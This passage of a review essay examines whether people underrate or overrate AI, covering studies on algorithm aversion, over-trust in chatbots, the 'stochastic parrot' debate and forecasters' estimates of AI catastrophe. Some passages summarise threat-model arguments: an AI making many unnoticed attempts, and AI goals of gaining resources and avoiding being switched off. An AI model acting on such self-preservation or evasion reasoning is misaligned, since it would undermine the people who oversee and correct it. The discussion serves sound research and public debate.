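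The difference is modest, roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Some readers may also have assumed that engineers would build mining robots to understand less. The motive was also to avoid guilt, and the ability was awareness of harm, not skill at a task. In another of their experiments, a threat to distinctiveness didn't go with a lower opinion of robots. People who watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring (5.06 out of 10, against 4.08 for those who heard the opposite), yet they were more comfortable with the idea of robots serving them in a shop.

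Even the ideal experiment could detect only a motive that operates while people are judging the work. Someone might have decided years ago that machines can't be creative, because the alternative was unpleasant to think about, and have sincerely expected AI art to be bad ever since. The experiment couldn't distinguish that person from someone who reached the same opinion by reading bad AI poems.

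## Rejecting and over-trusting advice from AI

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies that address more directly than any label experiment whether a threat to human identity makes people deny a machine's competence. According to Wang, zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI, in which one side can gain only if the other loses, make AI seem more threatening to human identity. People defend themselves by denying AI's competence and by "identification refusal", which presumably means refusing to see anything of themselves in AI. The effect was larger when the AI was superior and when humans and AI shared the task, and smaller when the task was dangerous.

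This would strongly support the second link, but Wang appears to have published only a two-sentence abstract for a conference poster. The abstract omits sample sizes, effect sizes and study designs, as well as how Wang measured competence denial and whether the ratings could be compared with the AI's real performance.

In Wang's study, the effect was larger when the AI was superior. If participants denied a superior AI's competence more firmly, prior belief would be a poor explanation, because news of superior performance should raise low expectations. But "the effect" may refer only to aversion, and people can avoid a strong competitor while recognising its strength, as the Luddites did. The result for dangerous tasks doesn't settle whether participants denied the AI's competence or were only averse to it, because few people want their identity or living to depend on dangerous work such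 as defusing bombs.

### Resisting AI without doubting it

Other research on zero-sum beliefs is larger but deals less with ability. *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, by Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, reports two representative surveys, three experiments and a field study on social media, with a total of 39,004 participants. Most respondents saw a gain in a technology's autonomy as a loss of their own. This belief made them less willing to adopt the technology. Aligning the technology's goals with people's own was one of two ways to reduce this aversion.

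The researchers think the belief that a machine's autonomy reduces its user's own is often mistaken. Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis pointed out in an earlier paper, *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products* (2023), that autonomous products save time and free people from chores. This argument is convincing for a robot vacuum cleaner, but less so for software that decides who gets a loan. People who worry about losing autonomy to a machine are taking the machine's autonomy seriously, so they can refuse the product without discounting its abilities.

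Some opponents of AI have moral reasons that don't depend on how well it works. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants didn't oppose using AI, but most of those who did would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial.

The survey of Polish students that linked belief in human uniqueness to lower acceptance of generative AI also measured two kinds of unease, and both had a stronger link to lower acceptance. Among the 296 students, acceptance of AI as a work associate correlated at −0.56 with fear of interacting with AI, −0.44 with unease about humanlike AI, and −0.23 with belief in human uniqueness. Based on the squared correlations, fear of interaction accounts for about 31% of the variation in acceptance, and belief in uniqueness for about 5%.

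Even that 5% may not be due to belief in human uniqueness. Students who held this belief more strongly also tended to be more afraid of interacting with AI (a correlation of 0.50). The published figures imply that among equally fearful students, the belief had almost no link with acceptance (a partial correlation of about +0.07). The belief could still matter, because it might be what makes people fearful.

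The survey also suggests that accepting AI is different from rating its abilities highly. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* started with eight statements, all worded so that agreement would show a positive attitude to AI. One was that generative AI won't surpass human intellectual abilities in the student's lifetime. The researchers dropped it from the final scale because the answers didn't fit with those about using AI at work.

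### When people prefer the machine

Research on how people respond to machine advice has long produced conflicting results. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) recounts that an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found people less forgiving of a machine's errors than of a human's, while a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred a machine's advice. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues tried to reconcile these results in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 elsewhere.

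The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate averages for four kinds of task, with eight outliers removed. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

For impersonal tasks such as forecasting sales, people turned to AI when it seemed better than humans. If superior machines generally made people defend human distinctiveness, we would expect them to avoid AI in these cases. For personal tasks such as therapy, people preferred a human whether or not AI seemed more capable, so their refusal to use AI is little evidence of what they think of its ability. Lu attributes this preference to people wanting to feel different from other people and thinking AI will miss what is special about their case. This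 desire for individuality is unrelated to how humans differ from machines.

The meta-analysis can't show whether anyone underrated AI. According to MIT Sloan, coders rather than participants rated how capable AI seemed in each context, and nobody compared those ratings with AI's actual performance. The studies listed in the supplement also date from 2022 or earlier.

A second meta-analysis suggests that opinions of AI were already improving by then. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and argued that resistance to AI depends on context, changes quickly and often comes from the way researchers study it. Their analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. Cognitive responses (roughly, what people think of the AI) favoured humans by 0.51 in studies from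 before 2010. In studies from 2020 onwards that difference had disappeared, at 0.02 in AI's favour, although feelings and behaviour still favoured humans by 0.17 and 0.19. Cognitive responses probably include more than ratings of ability, but they are the closest of the three measures to capability discounting.

People's preference also depends on whether the human is an expert. About four-fifths of the results came from comparing AI with a human expert, and in those comparisons people preferred the expert by 0.27. They had no preference when the human was not an expert, so this looks like ordinary respect for expertise.

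When studies described the AI as performing as well as the human, people still preferred the human by 0.23, which fits the human distinctiveness theory better. That preference may be discounting, or it may be like paying more for a hand-carved chair. The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots, which in that theory should be especially threatening if they look human. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger resistance to robots (0.83, against 0.24 for algorithms), though from only 13 results.

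### Overruling a good lie detector

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from an imaginary AI lie detector and the AI's degree of confidence. The AI was right 54% of the time for some people and 89% of the time for others. People generally do no better than chance at this task, so those with the more accurate AI should mostly have followed its verdicts.

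People often didn't follow the AI's advice. Loconte and colleagues measured how well judgments separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The better AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who had its help scored 0.76. These people rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, with an average of 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (they did better). They also rated the average human slightly above the AI, at 6.06.

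This is capability discounting, since participants knew the AI's accuracy and still rated themselves above it, but they probably weren't doing it to protect human superiority. They mainly overruled the AI when it judged that someone was lying, and departed further from its more confident accusations. They were much more willing to accept its judgment that an account was true. Someone protecting human superiority should resist both verdicts, while someone who assumes people are usually honest, or dislikes making accusations, would resist only the accusations. Loconte and colleagues discuss both explanations, as well as people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies. The larger departures from confident accusations may also partly reflect the rating scale, because a verdict near the end of the scale leaves more room to disagree.

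### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found people making the opposite mistake of trusting AI too much. They used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

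In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

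| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who had the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, against 65%), although it was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. Someone who uses a calculator for one step of a problem, by contrast, is still doing the reasoning. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each question did not eliminate the pattern.

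The 80% figure overstates the surrender, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, since it reflects questions people would have got right by themselves. But following the chatbot was not foolish overall. If it was right on half the questions, people who had it averaged about 51%, slightly more than those without it. They also had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

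Overrating AI probably played some part, since people who trusted it more were considerably more likely to follow its wrong answers. But some people may have accepted its answers just to finish, without thinking highly of it.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that chatbots encourage such overrating by displaying their reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and users often see these steps or a summary of them. Lack and colleagues argue that the steps make the system appear to think, even though they may not match the process that produced the answer. Appearing to think isn't enough to make people defer to a system, since people can think too and most of them aren't qualified to calculate drug doses. Users defer when they also believe that the system knows more than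 they do. They may then assume that a system good at one task is good at others, for instance that a program that detects pneumonia on chest scans can diagnose illness in general.

The paper has no new data, and its premise that these models reproduce language without understanding it is disputed. But some of the studies it cites show people deferring to AI too readily. In one, an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Still, it is a mistake to believe a machine is superior only when it isn't, and by November 2026 machines were superior in a good deal of mathematics.

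If Lack and colleagues are right, people credit a machine with more ability when it seems to think like a person. The human distinctiveness theory predicts that the same resemblance leads people to deny the machine's ability. Both could happen, perhaps in different people, but no study discussed here tests the two predictions against each other.

### How the same people can make both mistakes

Some of the conflict arises because the studies offered different alternatives to AI. Most studies of aversion asked people to choose between an AI and another person, usually an expert, while Shaw and Nave's participants chose between an AI and their own effort. Someone could easily prefer a human doctor to a medical program in a survey, then accept a chatbot's answer to a health question that evening because no doctor is available.

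People also differ in how they respond to AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on diagnosing skin disease in which experienced doctors resisted bad advice better than members of the public did. If Wang's results hold up, people with zero-sum beliefs are especially likely to deny AI's competence.

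Both mistakes can come from the same habit of paying too little attention to how good a particular machine is. Someone who assumes that any AI is right 70% of the time will overrate a lie detector with 54% accuracy by 16 percentage points and underrate one with 89% accuracy by 19. Loconte and colleagues' participants behaved somewhat like this. Both groups rated themselves ahead of their AI, with an average of 6.51 among those given a nearly useless one and 5.95 among those given an excellent one, a difference of about half a point on a ten-point scale.

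People therefore do not generally discount AI's abilities. De Freitas and colleagues also note that aversion to existing robots may be a reasonable response to the robots' limitations. Anyone who claims that people belittle AI to protect human distinctiveness has to specify which people and which tasks, and explain why that motive didn't stop Shaw and Nave's participants from copying a chatbot's mistakes. People who overrate AI today may also come to underrate it if it improves and their opinion stays the same. Someone who thought in 2023 that chatbots were about as good at mathematics as a bright student was probably too generous. If they still thought so at the end of 2026, they were badly underrating the best models.

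## The argument that AI only imitates, and the charge of denial

Some people's low opinion of AI rests on an argument about what kind of thing a language model is, so no test score would change it. Cave's claim that ChatGPT is "destined to imitate" is a popular version of this argument. Linguists and cognitive scientists have developed it in more detail, and some of their opponents have replied that people believe it only because the alternative is too upsetting.

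### The case for "only imitation"

The best-known version of the argument that AI only imitates is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published when the leading language models were systems like GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Bender and colleagues started from the view that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The models learned from text, which is form alone. They could learn which words tend to go together, but nothing in their training connected the words to the things they stand for or to anyone's purpose in using them. Bender and colleagues called such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to probabilities.

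Bender and colleagues also argued that the output seems to make sense because readers supply the sense. Readers automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions, even when there is none. Nor were Bender and colleagues impressed by high scores on tests of language understanding, because other researchers had found the models relying on accidental clues in the questions.

This was a strong argument about the models of 2021, but training has changed since. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. When the reward depends on whether a calculation is right or a program runs, the model learns from more than the form of human text. It may still not learn meaning in the linguist's sense.

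Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to newer systems. They describe a model's writing as a random walk. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far, and picks one. They argue that this procedure distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true, and that larger models just estimate the probabilities better. They contrast this with people, who perceive the world, care about outcomes, reason about causes and can notice when they don't know something.

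The random walk is a fair description of how the model produces words, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at their probabilities. If a model given "34,825 + 6,071 =" puts nearly all the probability on 40,896, and does equally well with sums that never appeared in its training text, it must be doing something equivalent to addition. Producing words one at a time doesn't rule out reasoning, since a mathematician typing out a proof does the same.

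The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest takes this argument furthest. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (Guest, 2026) proposes using "AI" for any relationship in which people seem to hand mental work to an object, which would include the abacus and the alarm clock. Chess programs would count however old they are, so Guest can't be accused of the AI effect. Guest objects that chatbots hide human labour, and compares them to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a person inside the cabinet. In Guest's view, badly paid workers and people whose writing was taken by companies do much of what looks like machine thought. Guest calls the output "patchwork plagiarism" and warns that people who rely on it "forfeit what makes humans special".

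Hidden labour explains a lot about where a model's abilities come from. But the person in the cabinet chose the moves, whereas no hidden worker had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to pass on. Guest also wants researchers to "reject benchmarks as meaningful". This is reasonable when asking whether a machine has a humanlike mind, since two systems can give the same answers by different methods. But anyone who rejects benchmarks altogether can't use them as evidence that AI performs badly either.

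### Three claims in one phrase

"It only imitates" can mean at least three things about a language model:

- **No understanding.** It doesn't grasp what its words mean.
- **No reliable performance on new problems.** It fails when a task differs from what was in its training data.
- **No power to affect the world.** It produces only words, and nothing serious can come of them.

A system that lacks understanding can still produce correct new results, and it can still do harm. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet it correctly multiplies numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Guest cites it as a device that really does take over arithmetic. A virus understands nothing about the cells it infects, but it can kill people.

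A system can also be unreliable and still do harm, for example by writing propaganda, which has to be fluent but can be inaccurate. Researchers studying extremism asked GPT-3 about a Russian mercenary group, and Bender and colleagues reprinted its fluent answers.

Bender and colleagues compare language models to parrots, but much of their paper concerns the damage that models could do by repeating prejudice on a large scale, misleading people who trust fluent text, and helping those who misuse them deliberately. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the danger grows as the models improve, and that it remains even when the answers are accurate, because people stop evaluating claims for themselves. These writers are mostly not discussing human extinction, but the claim that models lack understanding is still not a reason to give a low catastrophe estimate.

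Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe require a system that can solve the problems between it and some harmful result, and that can act, for example by running code or persuading people. They don't require it to understand anything. Even if a system without understanding can't want anything, and so has no reason of its own to cause harm, it could still cause harm. Deep Blue steered its games towards checkmate without wanting to win, and a person with bad intentions can supply a goal that the machine lacks.

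People often shift, without noticing, from claims about how AI works to claims about what it can do. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer defends the parrot argument by saying "It doesn't matter what LLMs can do", because the argument describes how language models work. Denying that they understand on those grounds is consistent. But a few sentences later he says that a 1978 games console beat ChatGPT at chess because ChatGPT "literally cannot reason". If losing at chess is evidence that a system can't reason, then solving hard problems must be at least some evidence that it can.

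### Performance on new problems

The claim about new problems is the easiest to test. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave four models addition problems written in code. Each prompt listed which symbol stood for which digit or sign, then gave the sum. In one code, "what" meant 3, "is" meant 4, "France" meant plus, and so on, so 34,825 + 6,071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer was 40,896, in digits or in code, and the tempting wrong answer was "Paris". The researchers used five sums at each level of distraction and ran each sum ten times.

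| What the coded sum looked like | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Random words | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| A statement | 100% | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| A request for a longer answer | 100% | 94% | 60% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 94% | 88% | 40% | 40% |

Two of the models did much worse when the code looked like an ordinary request, so the distraction had an effect. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have "no genuine reasoning capacities" and attribute this to the nature of such models. But o1 is a language model too, and by these figures it got 247 of 250 answers right. If some language models almost lack this weakness, it can't come simply from being a language model. The version of o1 they tested was also a year old when the paper appeared. The researchers tried its successor,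 o3, on a few of the hardest sentences and show one wrong answer, which is too little to judge it by.

Their survey of earlier work also includes a case that doesn't fit their conclusion. ARC-AGI-2 was meant to test abstract reasoning, and leading models scored very low on it at first. Reasoning models and then coding agents raised the scores, and De Leeuw and colleagues themselves say this led to a third version of the test.

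The mathematical results of 2026 are a much harder test than coded addition. An open problem has no published solution for a model to copy, so solving one shows that a model can succeed on a new problem, however it does so. The computer-checked proofs also rule out Bender and colleagues' explanation that machine text seems to make sense because readers supply what is missing. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows.

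Reliability is a separate question, since OpenAI's model failed on roughly nine in ten of the open problems it attempted. That record is impressive by human standards, but the failure rate would be unacceptable in tasks where a mistake could kill people. A high failure rate offers little protection if an AI can make thousands of attempts unnoticed and needs only one to succeed. It offers much more if the first failed attempt raises an alarm. Skeptics can therefore still argue that AI is too unreliable to carry out a long plan in which one mistake would give it away. Settling that requires evidence about error rates and how well people detect errors, which calling AI a "parrot" doesn't provide.

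### Human-centred bias in judging models

De Leeuw and colleagues asked whether models reason "in a human-like sense", but they didn't give the task to any people. People might have found it hard too. They are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. Shaw and Nave's unaided participants got fewer than half of their tempting questions right, and nobody concludes from this that humans have no genuine reasoning capacities.

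The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation". He coined the term for animal research, where scientists sometimes compared an animal's performance with an inflated idea of what people can do, and later applied it to artificial neural networks. The complaint that chatbots invent facts, repeat clichés and give in to flattery may be accurate, but it shows a difference from humans only if humans do these things less.

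The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two further kinds of human-centred bias. In what they call auxiliary oversight, researchers treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, when something else may have caused the failure. A student can know the material and fail the exam by misreading the instructions. The coded sums may have had this problem, because developers train chatbots to obey requests such as "answer in one word", and in the code that request conflicted with the instruction to add. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases might test something other than handling symbols.

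Their other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the tendency to dismiss a machine's good performance as fake because the machine used a method that humans don't. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly avoid this, since they say that models can produce useful text and object to how they produce it. But they sometimes draw conclusions about performance from the method. They say that a language model can't withhold judgment because it must always produce an output. Yet that output can be "I don't know". They would answer that this is just another string of words with no sense of uncertainty behind it. They may be right, but researchers can still measure whether a model says "I don't know" when it should, however it works inside.

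Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to study what happens inside the models as well as their scores, and to let the evidence decide in each case. They don't conclude that models have human abilities. None of these biases depends on feeling threatened, so someone can underrate AI without any wish to feel special. Before language models, humans were the only fluent speakers anyone had met, so people naturally take human methods as the standard, just as people in Turing's day judged all machines by the ones they had seen.

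### The charge of denial

In December 2025 the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg wrote in VentureBeat that society had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". He argued that people call AI a bubble and its output "slop" because they can't bear the prospect of humans losing "cognitive supremacy", and that denial is the first stage of grief. He added that denial would leave people "less prepared for the risks". His article is a popular version of nearly the whole argument that the wish to protect human distinctiveness leads people to low catastrophe estimates.

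Benjamin Bratton, in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, had already used the same stages. He compared AI to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, which also removed humans from a privileged place. But Bratton was more careful, calling his stages a typology and not a psychological diagnosis. He also gave some of the deniers credit, since their attacks on early AI helped push the field towards methods that worked better.

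Rosenberg's evidence is mostly about AI's progress. He says that AI is far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years earlier, which suggests that people had underrated it. He also cites a survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their investment in AI during 2025, but investment also rises in a bubble. Even a bubble would not show that the technology doesn't work, because bubbles concern prices and profits. Britain's railways worked despite the railway bubble of the 1840s. Rosenberg offers only his personal opinion, and no evidence, about why people doubt AI.

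The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, divides denial into three beliefs: that AI is incompetent, that it is a stochastic parrot, and that it won't affect the economy much. He answers the parrot argument well by pointing out that if a chatbot does in a moment what used to take skilled people weeks, the world will change regardless of how the chatbot does it. He also suggests that human thinking may be largely pattern-matching too, so that a chatbot plays chess more as Kasparov did than as Deep Blue did. His answer doesn't need this claim, which is much harder to defend. He also called chatbots "astonishingly good" at chess, which is hard to reconcile with losing to the old games console.

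In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, January 2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens replied to another version of Rosenberg's article. He complained that Rosenberg had named no deniers. He also pointed out that Rosenberg had confused denialism, which means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming evidence, with denial, which is a way of coping with distress. A person who merely disagrees about AI needn't be doing either. Stevens called the label "poisoning the well", which means turning an audience against people before it hears their arguments.

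Stevens is right about this. His publisher asks readers for donations in the name of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the same commitment that Rosenberg thinks is clouding people's judgment, but this doesn't weaken Stevens's objections.

A single explanation is unlikely to fit everyone who doubts AI. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the writer Benjamin Riley tried to map the skeptics he knew, in response to the journalist Casey Newton, who had sorted critics into those who think AI is fake and those who think it is dangerous. Riley found at least nine groups, according to Willison (2024) in *11th December 2024*. Willison accepts his place among the technical skeptics, who want to understand what AI can do and enjoy finding where it breaks, so grief is an odd explanation for their doubts. Others dislike AI and pay it little attention. Transformer's *The left is missing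 out on AI* argues that this leaves them unable to influence it, but it doesn't follow that they fear losing their place in the universe.

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students in a Boston University research group, give a more specific account of motive in *why smart people make weak arguments*. They argue that many academics, writers and artists accept poor arguments against AI because the technology threatens their income and status. They add that opposing AI is a way to show moral seriousness in these circles, and that people who disagree risk a pile-on, which is the kind of social pressure Kahan's theory requires. But a threat to income is a realistic threat, and wanting to keep one's status as an illustrator or professor is different from believing that humans are special. The essay also relies on observation and doesn't measure anyone's motives.

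Kumar and colleagues also mention a less embarrassing explanation, that many critics have used only models several years out of date. Their own essay shows how easily people fall behind. They remark that models on their own are incapable of "cutting-edge research", which is no longer true in mathematics. They were defending AI's usefulness when they wrote this, so they had no obvious reason to play it down.

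### Why a motive doesn't refute a belief

Kumar and colleagues say outright that a critic's motive doesn't refute the critic's argument. Thinking otherwise commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from people's reasons for holding it.

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied this fallacy in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, an April Fools' Day paper that gives seven "proofs" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One proof begins with the observation that our ancestors had good reason to fear creatures bigger than themselves. They argue that evolution therefore explains why people believe in supersized machines, and conclude that "we can safely assume this belief to be false". The evolutionary explanation might be correct, but machines larger than humans, such as cranes, exist regardless of why people believe in them.

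Another of the proofs parodies the claim that AI lacks understanding. According to this proof, a machine might become large in the ordinary physical sense, but it would never *truly* be large, in the sense in which people are "larger than life". The physically large machine could still crush someone, whether or not it was "truly" large.

Some of the arguments the parody mocks are better than they look, because anyone can measure a crane but there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence. In one proof, Garfinkel and colleagues argue that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, and the matching complaint about "human-level intelligence" is quite reasonable. They show that certain forms of argument prove nothing, but not that machines will surpass people.

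They were criticizing people who explain away the fear of AI. Rosenberg explains away the absence of fear, and he would make the same mistake if he used that explanation to show that AI is powerful.

### When a motive does matter

A motive matters when people have to take someone's word for something. What someone says about AI is useful evidence only if they would probably have said something else had the facts been different. For a person who says that AI is weak, the strength of the evidence is a ratio:

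P(says AI is weak, given that it is weak) ÷ P(says AI is weak, given that it is strong)

Suppose that an expert with nothing at stake would call AI weak 90% of the time if it were weak and 20% of the time if it were strong. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so hearing this expert call AI weak should raise a listener's confidence that it is weak from 50% to about 82%. An expert whose career depends on AI being weak might call it weak 95% of the time if it were weak and 90% of the time if it were strong. The ratio is then only about 1.06, and the listener's confidence should rise from 50% to about 51%. A listener who learns of the motive should therefore return to roughly 50%, but not go below it, because the expert's bias is not evidence that AI is strong.

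When a computer has checked a proof, readers don't have to trust the mathematician who wrote it, so the mathematician's motives are irrelevant to whether it is correct. Motives matter more when someone is choosing which facts to report. Kumar and colleagues note that critics often give accurate but incomplete information, and a reader who knows what a writer would like to be true can guess what might be missing. Motives matter most for catastrophe estimates, which depend heavily on personal judgment and can't be checked against events in time to correct them.

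Anyone who alleges a motive still has to show that it exists, and it is easy to guess wrong. deBoer suspected that Mounk was defensive about AI because he used it for most of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting that Mounk does not use AI that way.

### Motives for high estimates

People also have motives for believing that AI is powerful and dangerous. deBoer thinks enthusiasm and alarm about AI both draw on dissatisfaction with modern life and a natural tendency to assume that one's own time is the most important in history. He compares them to a long series of religious and political movements that expected the world to be transformed. Bratton suggests that talk of doom attracts people in the AI industry because it makes them "Very Important People", with everyone's future in their hands. Money could also motivate researchers to believe in the danger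 if their salaries depend on it being real.

The same test applies to them. If someone would announce a 20% chance of catastrophe whatever the evidence, their estimate is not evidence about the risk, and a listener should return to their earlier estimate rather than conclude that the risk is close to zero. deBoer's list of failed prophecies is more useful as a record of how often such predictions come true, which is a reason to start with a low estimate, than as evidence of anyone's state of mind. Even as a record, it is an imperfect comparison, because most of those prophets had no working machines to point to.

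Funding is especially hard to interpret because salaries may influence people's estimates, but people who already think AI might kill everyone are also more likely to take a job trying to prevent it. Safety researchers would therefore be likely to have a high average estimate even if their salaries had no influence on them. Comparing the same people's estimates before and after they joined the field would be more informative, as would asking those who have left.

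The heads of AI companies have a simple motive for claiming that their products will be extremely capable. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Elon Musk, who said in early 2026 that AI might be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2031. Executives' motives for talking about catastrophe are more mixed. Calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, which may please investors, but it also invites regulation and lawsuits. So it isn't obvious whether to adjust an executive's catastrophe estimate up or down.

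The most useful testimony comes from people who would prefer that what they are saying were not true. Kasparov praised the machine that was trying to replace him as the world's best player, and some mathematicians called AI's proofs deeply creative while worrying about the future of their profession. Rosenberg's article both praises AI and says that it is "getting too smart too fast". Mind Matters identifies him as the chief executive of an AI company, so his praise deserves some discount, but it is harder to see what his company gains from the warning.

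## What forecasters with near-zero catastrophe estimates doubted

Some people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe close to zero have explained their reasoning at length, so readers can check whether doubts about what machines can do led them to that estimate. Most are superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments on short-range forecasting questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting dangers to humanity. The organisers designed the tournament to reward both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For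 a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was greatest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. (This is Josh Rosenberg, not the Louis Rosenberg who wrote about AI denial.)

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of these results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, or that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

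The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, whose tournament estimates had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held moderated video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

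Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, not because of anything a skeptic had told them.

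Because the researchers chose people who already disagreed, the gap can't show how divided forecasters are in general. But it remained after a good deal of argument, and by the end each group could summarise the other's case well. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some AI experts think we can always turn AI off, but it doesn't explain these skeptics' views.

### What the two groups disagreed about

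Rosenberg and colleagues traced most of the written debate to four disagreements:

- how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant area
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain hard, even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The most obvious place to look for capability discounting is the disagreement about timing, which depends on how much ability the question specifies. Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The skeptics gave this a median probability of 90% and the concerned group 88%. But when asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450, with three skeptics answering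 never.

The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest to automate, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag well behind software, and AI would need physical abilities to gain control of physical resources. People might also build powerful AI but not use it widely, either because of its cost or because they collectively decide not to. The median skeptic gave that outcome a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

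The disagreement about goals has less to do with ability. The skeptics thought an AI could have any number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. One skeptic, whom the researchers call Gus, suggested that a silicon life form might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. The concerned group answered that having more resources and not being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous.

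Gus also called extinction "an ASI sentience risk" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and thought that getting from "pattern matching" to sentience would take new breakthroughs. Someone who holds this view can expect AI to become extremely able but still want nothing. Moving the line between humans and machines from thinking to feeling could lower a catastrophe estimate in this way. However, Gus left open whether machines would become sentient and gave no sign of hoping they wouldn't.

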